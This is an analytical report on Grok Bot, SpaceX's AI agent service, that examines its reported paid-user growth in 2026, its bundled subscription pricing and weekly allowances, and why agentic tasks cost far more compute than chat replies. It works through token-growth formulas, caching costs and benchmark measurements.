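# Grok Bot's paid-user growth and its compute costs in late 2026

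## What Grok Bot is and how it is sold

Grok Bot is a service from the AI division of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It runs AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, such as answering support email or filing expenses, without a person at the keyboard. On 20 October 2026 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users, double the September number. On 1 November Musk wrote on X that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", as Osmonbekov reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026).

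A product can gain customers quickly and still lose money on each one when customers pay a flat fee but the amount of work done for them varies. Whether this describes Grok Bot depends partly on what subscribers get for their money, which is hard to determine because nobody can buy Grok Bot on its own.

SpaceX's AI division now calls itself SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, as Smith explains in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (2026). It was called xAI when SpaceX announced the acquisition on 2 February 2026, and SpaceXAI during the summer. Grok is the name of its language models and its chat app. Grok Bot is a different app, as SpaceXSI stresses in its *Frequently asked questions*. Users sign in to Grok Bot with an account from Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX also bought in 2026.

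### Chatbots, agents and tokens

A chatbot responds only when the user sends a message. A language model reads the message along with the earlier conversation and writes a reply. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a set of possible actions, such as opening a web page, clicking a button, searching a mailbox or running a command. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or a person has to make a decision.

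SpaceXSI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), mentions an agent in the company's own operations team that processes invoices arriving in Gmail. A chatbot can find the total on an invoice if someone pastes in the text. An agent processing the invoice would have to search the mailbox for new bills, open the attachment, identify the supplier and amount, find the matching purchase order in another program, compare the two, enter the bill and check that the entry saved. Each step takes at least one turn of the loop, and an expired login or unexpected pop-up adds more. SpaceXSI's product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, shows two agents dividing the job. One reports three new invoices, and the other checks them against the purchase orders, finds that two match and refers the third to an employee.

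SpaceXSI calls each of these agents a Bot. In *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), it defines a Bot as a worker that the user creates for a specific job, and it expects most users to run several. Each Bot has its own name, conversation and memory. It signs in to websites as a person would, or uses a connector (a structured link to an app) if one exists. All of a user's Bots share one computer in the cloud, so they can keep working after the user shuts the laptop. A user can save a job as a routine, which the Bot repeats on a schedule or when a particular event occurs. The user can also require the Bot to ask before it sends, buys or deletes anything.

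SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) lists uses ranging from drafting sales messages and handling customer refunds to sitting in on meetings and auditing a user's email and subscriptions around the clock. The auditing has no natural end. SpaceXSI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) contrasts a chat session, which stops when the conversation stops, with an agent that outlasts any one session. A person's typing speed and patience limit how much a chatbot runs, but they hardly limit a Bot.

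Providers measure all this work in tokens, counting both those a model reads and those it writes. A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, or a piece of an image. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* say that outside developers pay $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written for Grok 4.7, the model it released in September 2026, with a reduced rate of $0.50 per million for text the model has already processed. All three rates double for requests longer than 200,000 tokens. At the basic rates, a chat exchange in which the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 costs half a cent. An agent incurs such a charge at every turn of its loop.

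Those are selling prices, and the provider's own expense may be lower or higher. Serving cost is what the provider spends to run a product for its users, excluding model training and data center construction. For Grok Bot, it covers the computation behind the models and the cloud computers, and probably some payments to competitors. At the launch, Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted that the company did not appear to disclose which models it used. SpaceXSI has since explained that Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, that the model can come from another company, and that users can neither pick it nor see which one was used. Users pay the same price per token whichever model is chosen, so if an outside model costs SpaceXSI more than its own, SpaceXSI pays the difference.

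### From internal prototype to version 1.0

Grok Bot began as a prototype for SpaceXAI's staff, who, according to the launch post, set up Bots for sales, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes. The public beta opened on 11 August 2026, according to both the launch post and the release notes. Only subscribers to three expensive plans could use it: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Large companies could join a waitlist. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* identifies the selling point as agents that use the same screens as people and can work several at a time.

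SpaceXSI says in *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support* (2026) that Cursor became part of the company on 14 August, three days after the launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already described the acquisition as done in early July, so the August date may mark the formal completion. The two companies were working together before 14 August. Cursor's plans were among those that included Grok Bot from launch day, and Cursor published its own launch announcement.

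On 21 August, SpaceXSI extended Grok Bot to the SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and standard Cursor Teams plans. *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (Copes, 2026) reports that the company also opened a limited trial to everyone else that day. SpaceXSI's news index lists the extension to the ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans under 26 August. The cheapest individual plan with Grok Bot cost $200 a month at launch, but fifteen days later a $30 plan included it.

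SpaceXSI then opened Grok Bot to large organizations on 3 September and gave its existing enterprise customers two weeks of free use, which they could extend to employees without a paid seat. It said at the time that thousands of organizations had adopted the product. It added Team Bots, which colleagues can share, on 28 September. On 12 October, eight days before Shotwell gave analysts the user figure, the company replaced its separate offers to new customers with a bundle called The X Subscription.

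Version 1.0 ended the beta in November, though the exact day is uncertain. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) is dated 2 November, but the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干* (2026), reported on 12 November that the release had come out early that morning. In this version, Bots can join video calls and Microsoft Teams, and they can propose work that nobody has asked for. SpaceXSI said it had cut the resources a Bot needs per task, without giving a figure.

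### Plans and prices

Since 12 October, new customers have bought Grok Bot as part of The X Subscription, which also covers the Grok chat app, Cursor and the paid features of X. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists five plans. The last column of the table below gives each plan's price per unit of use, where one unit is the Plus plan's allowance.

| Plan | Price per month | Includes Grok Bot | Included use | Price per unit of use |
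|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | Limited | – |
| Plus | $8 | No | 1 unit | $8.00 |
| Premium | $30 | Yes | 4 units | $7.50 |
| Super | $100 | Yes | 15 units | $6.67 |
| Ultra | $200 | Yes | 50 units | $4.00 |

An Ultra subscriber who uses the whole allowance therefore pays a little over half as much per unit as a Premium subscriber who does the same. The product page gives slightly smaller multiples for Grok Bot, 3.5 times Premium for Super and 12 times for Ultra, but the pattern is the same. Volume discounts are common, but this one goes to the customers most likely to run several Bots all week. SpaceXSI's *Pricing* page recommends Super for people who use agents daily and Ultra for "power users".

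The bundle was also a price cut. According to SpaceXSI, the $30 Premium plan includes the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which used to cost $90 a month together. Few people can have paid for all three, so revenue per customer surely fell by less than two thirds. Teams pay the same price per seat as individuals, and large enterprises negotiate their own terms.

Existing subscribers did not have to move. They can keep their old plan at the old price, which means that two systems now run side by side. Cursor's *Plans and billing* sorts the older individual plans into three levels of Grok Bot use:

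- Cursor Pro, SuperGrok and X Premium+ give the least.
- Cursor Pro+ and SuperGrok Plus give more.
- Cursor Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy give the most.

Members of the older Cursor Teams plans also have access to Grok Bot. The cheaper SuperGrok Lite plan does not include it. Someone who subscribes to both a Cursor plan and a SuperGrok plan gets only the larger of the two allowances but is still billed for both plans.

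Prices for these plans varied widely. At launch, Cursor Ultra cost $200 a month and a Cursor Teams Premium seat cost $120, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026), a log of changes to the company's website. Amplifying's *grok build*, a guide to SpaceXSI's coding agent, lists SuperGrok at $30 and the most expensive plan customers can buy without a salesperson at $300.

None of these prices is for Grok Bot alone. The $30 Premium subscription also covers chat, image and video generation, coding agents and a mostly ad-free X, and a subscriber may have signed up for any of them. SpaceXSI can measure what Grok Bot costs to run, but its revenue from Grok Bot depends on how it divides the subscription fee among these products. The exception is use beyond the subscription, which customers pay for separately.

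### The weekly allowance

A weekly allowance limits how much work the flat fee covers. Customers who use it up have to wait or pay more. On The X Subscription, chat, images, voice, Cursor and Grok Bot all draw on the same allowance, so a long Bot job on Monday can leave less for coding on Thursday. SpaceXSI presents the weekly reset as a protection for customers, since one heavy day cannot use up a whole month. The weekly limit also protects SpaceXSI by capping how much included work each subscriber can demand. The plan descriptions list the allowances only as multiples of one another, without a number of tokens or a dollar value, so a customer cannot tell in advance how many invoices $30 will process.

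When the pool runs out, customers on the new plans can spend prepaid credit, which SpaceXSI charges according to token cost, or wait for the next refill. On the older plans, Grok Bot has a weekly limit separate from the Grok app's. Once customers reach it, Cursor bills extra use to those who have turned this option on, and for everyone else Grok Bot stops until the week resets. Customers can cap their extra spending, but Cursor warns that the cap will not interrupt a Bot mid-run, so a long task can exceed it. Customers on The X Subscription can earn a reset of their allowance by inviting a friend to Grok Bot, a reward that SpaceXSI provides in computation instead of cash.

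SpaceXSI rations the work its agents do, which is clearest in the free trial. The trial is a credit that expires after seven days, and the company deducts from it according to the steps an agent takes and the tokens it uses, regardless of how many messages the user sends. A single large task, which the user might start with one sentence, can use up the entire credit.

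## What "800,000 paid weekly users" counts

Shotwell said on SpaceX's October earnings call that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, Osmonbekov reports. She called businesses "the fastest-growing category" and said they were using it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. Musk described "the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen in my life". He said customers were spending more time with Grok Bot each week as the company improved it, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). TechSpot notes that Musk has given no exact figures for what Grok Bot costs or earns.

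Osmonbekov and TechSpot put the October number at double September's, while the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), in *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026), reports that it had more than doubled. SpaceX had given an earlier figure at a presentation in London. The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم (Emarat Al Youm), in *بعد شهر من إطلاقه.. وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف* (2026), reported on 23 September that Grok Bot had attracted more than 400,000 users within a month of its launch, which would make 800,000 a little less than double. But the newspaper's headline doesn't specify paying users. If the London figure included people on free trials, Grok Bot had fewer paying users in September, and their number may well have more than doubled.

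Shotwell's remark about businesses concerns their growth rate, and the fastest-growing group can still be small. For example, if business users rose from 10,000 to 40,000 in a month while individual subscribers rose from 390,000 to 760,000, business users would have quadrupled but would still make up only 5% of the total. The press accounts of the call do not give the actual split.

Musk's claim of the fastest growth is hard to test because he did not name a measure or a rival. In absolute numbers, at least one other agent grew faster that autumn. Meta's Muse passed 10 million users in the United States and Canada about six weeks after its launch, according to *Grok Bot用户连续16天增长！马斯克强调增长速度前所未见* (2026), published by the Chinese finance site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney). That figure may include users who do not pay.

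His remark about weekly use matters more for costs. If the number of users doubles and each uses Grok Bot 10% more, total work rises to 2.2 times its earlier level. Subscription revenue at most doubles if the average fee stays the same, and rises less if some new users were already paying for their plan.

### Who is a paid weekly user?

None of these reports gives SpaceX's definition of the measure. IT之家 uses the term "paid weekly active users", and weekly active users normally means the number of people who use a product at least once in seven days. The most natural reading is that a paid weekly user has a paid plan that includes Grok Bot and used Grok Bot at least once that week. However, both "paid" and "used" could be defined in more than one way.

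The total counts each paid user once a week, regardless of how much they use Grok Bot. A programmer who subscribes to Cursor Pro, creates one Bot and never returns would count that week but not the next. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of Atreides Management, would also count once, although 东方财富网 reports that he runs 17 agents in Grok Bot. Serving him probably costs far more than serving the programmer.

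Because a Bot can work unattended, "used" is ambiguous in a way that it isn't for a chat app. Someone can set up a routine that sorts email every morning and then go on vacation for two weeks. SpaceX would include that customer in the total during the vacation if it counts accounts in which a Bot did some work, but not if it counts people who opened the app. The first method would also include people who had lost interest, because a forgotten routine could keep running until the subscription ended.

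SpaceX would presumably count an employee who uses a team seat, because the employer pays for it. A seat that nobody uses would not count, even though it brings in the same money. It is less clear whether SpaceX counted employees without a paid seat who used Grok Bot during the two free weeks it offered enterprise customers in September. Their employers were paying customers, but paid nothing for that use. Team Bots launched on 28 September, just before the October count, and a single shared Bot might have added a dozen colleagues to the total.

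The count of paid users should exclude trial users. IT之家 reports that Musk said Grok Bot has no free tier and that everyone pays except people on a trial, so he himself distinguishes the two groups. This matters because the trial lasts seven days, the same length as the counting period. If SpaceX did count trial users, each week's total would include new users who had not yet decided whether to buy.

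The case with the largest effect on revenue may be the person who bought a plan for another product. Someone who pays SpaceX for X Premium+ to avoid advertising, and one evening asks a Bot to compare flights, is a paid weekly user by any reasonable definition, even though the payment may have nothing to do with Grok Bot.

### Growth among existing subscribers

Grok Bot comes with plans that people buy for other reasons, so SpaceXSI could raise the count by including it in more plans. It extended access twice in August, and by the end of the month the ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans included Grok Bot. After each extension, more existing subscribers only had to try the product to count as paid weekly users.

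That group was large. According to Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*, the company's filing for its stock market listing said about 1.9 million people were paying for SuperGrok plans. If 21% of them had started using Grok Bot between the September and October counts, that would have added about 400,000 users without any new sales. The comparison is rough because the filing came before Grok Bot, its total may include plans that never gained access, and it leaves out everyone who pays for Cursor or X instead.

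The August extensions cannot explain the doubling by themselves, since both came before the September count. But the later growth may include many subscribers who had access for a month before they noticed the feature. Some of the growth probably also came from new customers, particularly businesses, more of which could sign up after 3 September. To separate the two groups, SpaceX would have to publish how many users bought or upgraded a plan after Grok Bot's launch. The doubling is therefore better evidence that paying customers wanted to try Grok Bot than that they were willing to pay for it.

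### Daily users

According to outside estimates, daily use grew even faster. IT之家 cites estimates that Grok Bot had fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September, about 155,000 on 20 September and more than 600,000 on 26 October. By then the number had risen for 16 days in a row, the longest run since the launch. The figures come from the investment site TIKR, which used web and app traffic estimates from Similarweb and other third-party data.

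Dividing these estimates of daily users by SpaceX's weekly numbers and multiplying by seven gives the average number of days per week a user is active. For September, 155,000 daily users and roughly 400,000 weekly users give about 2.7 days. For October, 600,000 and 800,000 give 5.25 days. If the figures all described the same group of people, the average user would have gone from under three days a week to more than five in little over a month. That would fit Musk's remark about rising use, but such a large change in habits seems unlikely, and there are simpler explanations.

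Shotwell's number dates from early October and the daily estimate from 26 October. If the 16-day run ended on that date, it began around 11 October, just before The X Subscription went on sale, and the number of weekly users had probably risen as well. At September's ratio of daily to weekly users, 600,000 daily users would mean about 1.5 million weekly users. SpaceX has not reported that number, but it would not be surprising after two weeks of uninterrupted growth and a price cut.

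The day of the week may also distort the comparison, because 20 September was a Sunday and 26 October a Monday. People presumably use invoice-processing software less on Sundays. But a 16-day run includes at least four weekend days, and office software rarely gains users on all of them, so the published series may be an average over several days. Averaging would remove most of the weekend effect.

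The daily and weekly figures may also describe different people. A traffic estimate can show that someone visited a site or opened an app, but not whether that person has a subscription, so the daily figures probably include trial users, whom a count of paid users should leave out. The daily figures could also miss customers who are asleep while their Bots work, whom SpaceX may count. The estimates support the claim that Grok Bot grew quickly in September and October, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people pay for it.

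### What 800,000 users might pay

Without a published revenue figure for Grok Bot, the user count is the best available starting point for estimating its revenue. For each plan in The X Subscription that includes Grok Bot, the table below compares what all 800,000 users would pay over three months at that plan's price with the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's AI division took in during the third quarter.

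| Price paid by every user | Total per month | Total per quarter | Share of the division's quarterly revenue | Weekly revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 (Premium) | $24 million | $72 million | 1.0% | $6.92 |
| $100 (Super) | $80 million | $240 million | 3.2% | $23.08 |
| $200 (Ultra) | $160 million | $480 million | 6.3% | $46.15 |

The weekly amounts are the monthly price multiplied by 12 and divided by 52.

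Even at $200 per user, Grok Bot would supply only a small part of the division's revenue, which also includes computing leases and the Cursor business (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The percentages overstate what Grok Bot could have contributed to that quarter at each price, because the quarter ended on 30 September, before the count reached 800,000, and Grok Bot was available for only about seven weeks of it.

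东方财富网 makes a similar calculation from the 600,000 daily users. At $30 a month each, it gets about $200 million a year, compared with a forecast of $48.9 billion for SpaceX's total revenue in 2026. But subscribers pay for the whole month whether or not they use Grok Bot on a given day, so daily users are the wrong basis. With 800,000 users, the same method gives $288 million. As the site argues, subscription income from Grok Bot is tiny for SpaceX on either figure, and its greater value to the company may be as a sign of demand for AI computing.

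The $24 million and $160 million totals are illustrations, and actual revenue could fall outside that range. Shotwell's count dates from early October, before The X Subscription went on sale on 12 October, so nearly all of the 800,000 must have been on older plans. Some of those plans cost less than $30 a month. SpaceXSI says that SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+ used to cost $90 a month together. SuperGrok cost $30, leaving $60 for the other two, so one of them cost less than $30 unless both cost exactly that. Large companies may negotiate even lower prices.

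Other customers paid more, up to $120 a month for a team seat and $300 for an individual plan. Some also bought extra use, and anyone with both a Cursor plan and a SuperGrok plan paid two fees but presumably counted as one user. The $160 million in the table is therefore not the maximum possible monthly total. If everyone had been on the $300 plan, which is unrealistic, the total would have been $240 million.

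SpaceX's earlier subscription figures show why list prices may overstate revenue. At $30 a month, the 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers in the company's filing would pay $684 million a year, but Pulse 2.0 reports that Grok and X subscriptions combined brought in only about $365 million in 2025. Part of the gap is probably timing, since people who joined late in the year paid for only a few months. Cheaper plans and discounts may explain some of the rest. The same problems affect any revenue estimate for Grok Bot, whose user numbers have grown much faster.

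A more serious difficulty is working out how much of the revenue is due to Grok Bot. If half of the 800,000 users would have kept their subscriptions without it, only $12 million of the $24 million a month they pay at the $30 price is additional revenue. SpaceX still has to pay for the work that all 800,000 request. Grok Bot may also persuade some subscribers not to cancel. Their continued fees benefit the company, but its accounts don't distinguish them from subscribers who would have stayed anyway.

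The weekly amounts are more useful than the totals for judging costs. A Premium subscriber brings in $6.92 a week, which has to cover Grok Bot and everything else in the plan. Outside developers pay $2 per million tokens for Grok 4.7 to read new text. At that rate, $6.92 would cover about 3.5 million tokens of reading, with nothing left for writing replies.

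## Why an agent's task uses far more model computation than a chat reply

An agent can read 3.5 million tokens in two office tasks, while a chatbot would have to write more than 2,000 short replies to read that many. Most of the difference comes from rereading. A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the program that runs the agent has to send it the whole record of the task at every step.

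### How the context grows

A model's context is the material it receives at one step. When a Bot starts processing a company's invoices, the context holds the Bot's instructions, a list of the actions it can take, its notes on the job and the user's request. Suppose this comes to 10,000 tokens. The model reads it and writes a short command to search the mailbox for new bills. The program runs the search and adds the command and the results to the context.

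If the command and the results take up 2,000 tokens, the model reads 12,000 tokens at step 2, where it opens one of the emails. At step 3 it reads 14,000, because the email is now in the context, and it requests the attachment. Every page, file or screenshot that comes back adds to the tokens the model reads at the next step. At this rate, it reads 88,000 tokens at step 40 to choose an action that may be a single click.

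Chatbots also resend earlier text. In its simplest form, a chat app stores all previous messages and replies and includes them in each new request, according to *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025). A long conversation therefore takes more computation per message than a short one, but most messages are short. In a conversation of 20 messages that starts at 1,500 tokens and grows by 600 each time, the model reads a total of 144,000 tokens, compared with 1.96 million in 40 steps of invoice processing.

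### The formula

Three quantities determine how much the model reads: the number of steps N, the starting context B, and the number of tokens g that each step adds. The model reads B tokens at step 1, B + g at step 2, B + 2g at step 3, and B + (N − 1)g at step N. The sum is:

Total input = N × B + g × N(N − 1)/2

The N × B term covers the starting context, which the model reads once per step. The rest is the history that builds up during the task. The model rereads the result of step 1 at all N − 1 later steps, the result of step 2 at N − 2 steps, and so on. The total number of rereads is (N − 1) + (N − 2) + … + 1 = N(N − 1)/2, which is close to N²/2 when N is large. If a task takes twice as many steps, the model reads about four times as much history.

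In the invoice example, the starting context accounts for 400,000 tokens and the history for 1.56 million. *TokenCast* (2026) presents a method for forecasting an agent's costs during a task. Its forecast of the remaining cost likewise depends on both the number of remaining calls and the length of the context in each.

The formula assumes that every step adds the same number of tokens and that nothing leaves the context. An agent can slow the growth by replacing its history with a summary. If it did this once, after step 20 of the invoice task, and continued from a context of 15,000 tokens, the total would fall from 1.96 million to about 1.31 million, including the tokens read to write the summary. However, the summary may omit a detail, forcing the agent to open the same file again.

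### The cost at Grok's list prices

Grok 4.6 came out the day after Grok Bot's launch. SpaceXSI's developer page *grok-4.6* lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, the same prices as Grok 4.7.

At these rates, a chat reply with 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output costs $0.006. The invoice task's 1.96 million input tokens cost $3.92. If the model writes 300 tokens per step, its 12,000 output tokens add $0.07, for a total of $3.99, or 665 times the cost of the chat reply.

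Providers reduce this computation through prompt caching. They store the intermediate results a model produces for each token and reuse them in the next request, as long as that request begins with exactly the same text. An agent's context suits caching well because each step normally leaves the earlier text unchanged and adds to the end. The stored results still take up memory, and the model still has to relate every new token to all the earlier ones.

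With perfect caching, the model processes only 88,000 tokens of the invoice task from scratch: the first 10,000, plus 2,000 more at each of the next 39 steps. The other 1.872 million come from the cache. At SpaceXSI's cached rate of $0.50, a quarter of the normal input price, the task would cost $1.18, or 197 times the chat reply. Some providers charge a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, which would bring the task to $0.62, or about 100 times the chat reply.

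The table applies the same assumptions to tasks of different lengths.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with perfect caching | Multiple of a chat reply, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.40 | $0.16 | 26 |
| 20 | 580,000 | $1.20 | $0.40 | 66 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $3.99 | $1.18 | 197 |
| 80 | 7,120,000 | $14.38 | $3.96 | 659 |

Caching makes each task cheaper, but the cost still rises faster than the number of steps. An 80-step task costs more than three times as much as a 40-step one. The weekly $6.92 from a Premium subscriber would cover about 1,150 chat replies but fewer than six 40-step tasks.

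Because cached reading makes up 79% of the $1.18, its price matters more than the advertised input and output prices. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, noted that SpaceXSI had kept Grok 4.5's $2 input and $6 output prices for Grok 4.6 but raised the cached price from $0.30 to $0.50. That increase raises the cost of the invoice task from $0.81 to $1.18.

Caching is imperfect in practice. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to model providers, publishes what its customers pay for Grok 4.6. At the provider with the most traffic, 71.9% of input tokens come from the cache and the average input price is $0.966 per million, which would put the invoice task at $1.97. *Grok 4.6 pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026) cites a higher cache rate of 90.3% from OpenRouter on the day of the model's release, with an average input price of $0.7448 per million. At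 that price, the task would cost $1.53.

OpenRouter's traffic includes single questions with nothing to reuse, so an agent may do better than these averages. But an agent may also lose its cache, because providers keep stored results only for a limited time. If the cache expired while a Bot waited for a person's approval, the model would have to process the whole context again. At step 40 of the invoice task, that would raise the step's price from 5 cents to 18 cents.

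Very long tasks also incur doubled rates for requests over 200,000 tokens, and Kharisma points out that these rates apply to the entire request. An agent whose context grows as in the example passes the limit at step 97, when the price of a step rises from about 10 cents to 21, even with perfect caching.

### Which model does the work?

List prices are a poor guide to SpaceXSI's costs. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes the new model as larger than Grok 4.6 but available at the same price and speed. A larger model normally needs more computation per token, so SpaceXSI's cost per token may well have risen.

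SpaceXSI has not published how Grok Bot assigns models to tasks, but some customers could see which models it had used in their Cursor usage records. Users in a Cursor support forum thread, *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, reported finding requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a fast version of Grok 4.6. A Cursor employee confirmed that such requests came from Grok Bot.

Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. It adds 25% to the input price for text it stores in the cache and takes 90% off for text it reads from the cache, as Artificial Analysis reported in July 2026. Without caching, the invoice task would cost $10.10 on Claude, two and a half times as much as on Grok. With perfect caching it would cost $1.79, only about 50% more than on Grok, because both companies charge $0.50 per million cached tokens. SpaceXSI presumably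 pays Anthropic close to the list price for Claude, unless it has negotiated a discount, while for Grok it pays only to run the model.

SpaceXSI charges twice as much for the fast version of Grok 4.7, which generates output at twice the speed of the standard version. If the cached rate also doubles, the invoice task would cost $2.37 instead of $1.18 for the same number of tokens.

In another forum thread, *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a Cursor Pro subscriber who had just tried Grok Bot for the first time reported $69.94 of model use, all included in the plan. That equals the cost of 59 invoice tasks at $1.18 each, and is ten times the weekly revenue from a $30 subscription. Grok Bot showed it as 35% of the weekly allowance, so the user calculated that the full allowance was worth about $200. One account is weak evidence of average use, and SpaceXSI may have spent much less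 than $69.94 on the computation. But if the dashboard used list prices, SpaceXSI's costs would have to be a small fraction of those prices for such a customer to be profitable.

### Measurements of agents at work

The most direct comparison of agents with chat comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study had eight language models attempt 500 real software problems four times each, with the relevant code and tests provided. On average, an agent's task used 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in a single reply.

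The invoice example gives a similar multiple for tokens, 986, but its cost multiple is only 197 because most of the tokens come from the cache. Bai and colleagues also found that input accounted for most of the gap. Their program carried the full history forward at every step, as in the formula, so if each step adds about the same amount, total input grows with the square of the number of steps. That is fast, but much slower than the "exponential" growth they describe.

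In a cost breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading cached tokens was the largest expense in every phase of the work, from planning to final checks, even though a cached token is far cheaper than any other kind. The most expensive individual steps were those where the agent brought in new material, such as a file or test results, or wrote something long.

Bug fixing is only one use of Grok Bot, and the models in this study date from 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark that more closely matches office work. Its 91 tasks come from four fictional projects, and each task has hundreds of input files, including emails, Slack messages and meeting transcripts. The AI model must produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation, and it can take up to 500 turns, each one pass through the agent loop.

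Based on figures from Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.6 needed about 53 turns and 5.5 million input tokens per task, while Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting needed about 103 turns and 22 million tokens. The per-task token figures are calculated from reported figures of 0.5 billion for Grok and 2 billion for Claude. Artificial Analysis calls those averages, but they must be totals for all 91 tasks, because Grok 4.6 can read at most 500,000 tokens at a time and so cannot use more than 26.5 million in 53 turns.

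Claude took roughly twice as many turns as Grok and read four times as much, as the formula predicts. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens, the formula matches Grok's total if each turn adds about 3,600 tokens, and Claude's if each adds about 4,000. The real growth per turn is probably somewhat lower, because a few very long tasks raise the total more than they raise the average number of turns. Even so, the invoice example's 2,000 tokens per step looks low for demanding office work. At Grok 4.6's prices, reading 5.5 million tokens with perfect caching costs about $3, or as much as 500 chat replies, not counting output.

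Grok and Claude differ in many ways, so comparing one model at different settings gives better evidence. Claude Opus 5 has effort settings that control how thoroughly it works. In the July tests, it averaged 76 turns and $10.41 per task at the "high" setting, and 103 turns and $17.79 at "max", an increase of 36% in turns and 71% in cost. Longer reasoning at each turn may explain part of the extra cost, but the result fits the pattern of costs growing faster than the number of steps.

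The type of task also matters. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on its general test suite and $2.59 per task on its coding-agent suite, about eight times as much. The general suite includes some agent tasks, so the gap between the coding tasks and plain question answering would be wider.

### What makes a task cheaper or more expensive

A Bot that works through a website has to look at the screen, click, and look again to see whether the click worked. One connector call can replace all the screenshots, clicks and retries, which is why *A deep dive into Grok Bot* recommends connectors to users who want to save their allowance. If one connector call replaced ten browser steps in the invoice task, the task would take 31 steps instead of 40, and the model would read 37% fewer tokens.

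The size of each result also affects the cost. If every step added 3,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the invoice task would cost $1.63 with perfect caching instead of $1.18. Screenshots can add many tokens, and models differ in how many they take. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 inspected images 21 times per task on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks. Using a connector instead doesn't always save tokens, because a search that returns the full text of 200 emails could easily add more than a screenshot of the inbox.

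Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Users may never see this text, but providers charge for it as output. Claude Fable 5 averaged 139,000 output tokens, including reasoning, and 67 turns per AA-Briefcase task, according to Artificial Analysis in July 2026. That is about 2,000 tokens per turn, nearly seven times the 300 in the invoice example. With 2,000 output tokens per step, the invoice task would cost $1.59, and more if the reasoning stayed in the context for later steps. But chatbots reason too, and if the chat reply also had 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it would cost $0.018 instead of $0.006. The agent's task would then cost about 90 times as much as the reply instead of 197 times.

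Mistakes add a lot of computation because they lengthen the context for every later step. Five failed clicks would lengthen the invoice task by 12.5%, from 40 steps to 45, but increase the model's total input by 24%. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues that the price per token is therefore almost no guide to the cost of a task, which depends mostly on the loop and how often it fails. That goes too far when the task and model are the same, because doubling the token price then doubles the bill. The argument is more convincing for comparisons between models. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems.

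They also found that the extra work often achieved nothing. When they ranked the four attempts on each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The researchers say this is probably because models can't reliably recognize a hopeless task and stop.

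Splitting a task among several Bots can raise or lower the total. SpaceXSI says Bots can hand work to one another and share context through group messages. If two Bots each did half of the invoice task in 20 steps and neither needed the other's history, they would read 1.16 million tokens between them instead of 1.96 million. If both had to read the same documents and then discuss them, much of that reduction would disappear.

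*SensingAgents* (2026) measured the token use of a system in which several agents identify what a person is doing from motion sensor data. The agents analyze the signals, debate their conclusions and reach a decision. This took 62,040 tokens per sample, compared with 15,000 for a single agent, but accuracy rose from 50.5% to 79.5%. The initial analysis used three fifths of the tokens, and the debate used only about a fifth. Sensor readings have little in common with office work, so the fourfold increase can't be used to estimate Grok Bot's costs.

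A Bot can also start separate coding agents in Cursor. According to a reply in the forum thread *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, these count against the customer's regular Cursor allowance instead of the Grok Bot one. On the older plans, the Grok Bot meter can therefore understate the computation a request causes.

### Why the cost is hard to predict

Bai and colleagues found that token use varied widely even when the same model attempted the same problem. The longest of four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many as another. Problems also differed from each other, with the most token-intensive one using about 7 million more tokens on average than the least.

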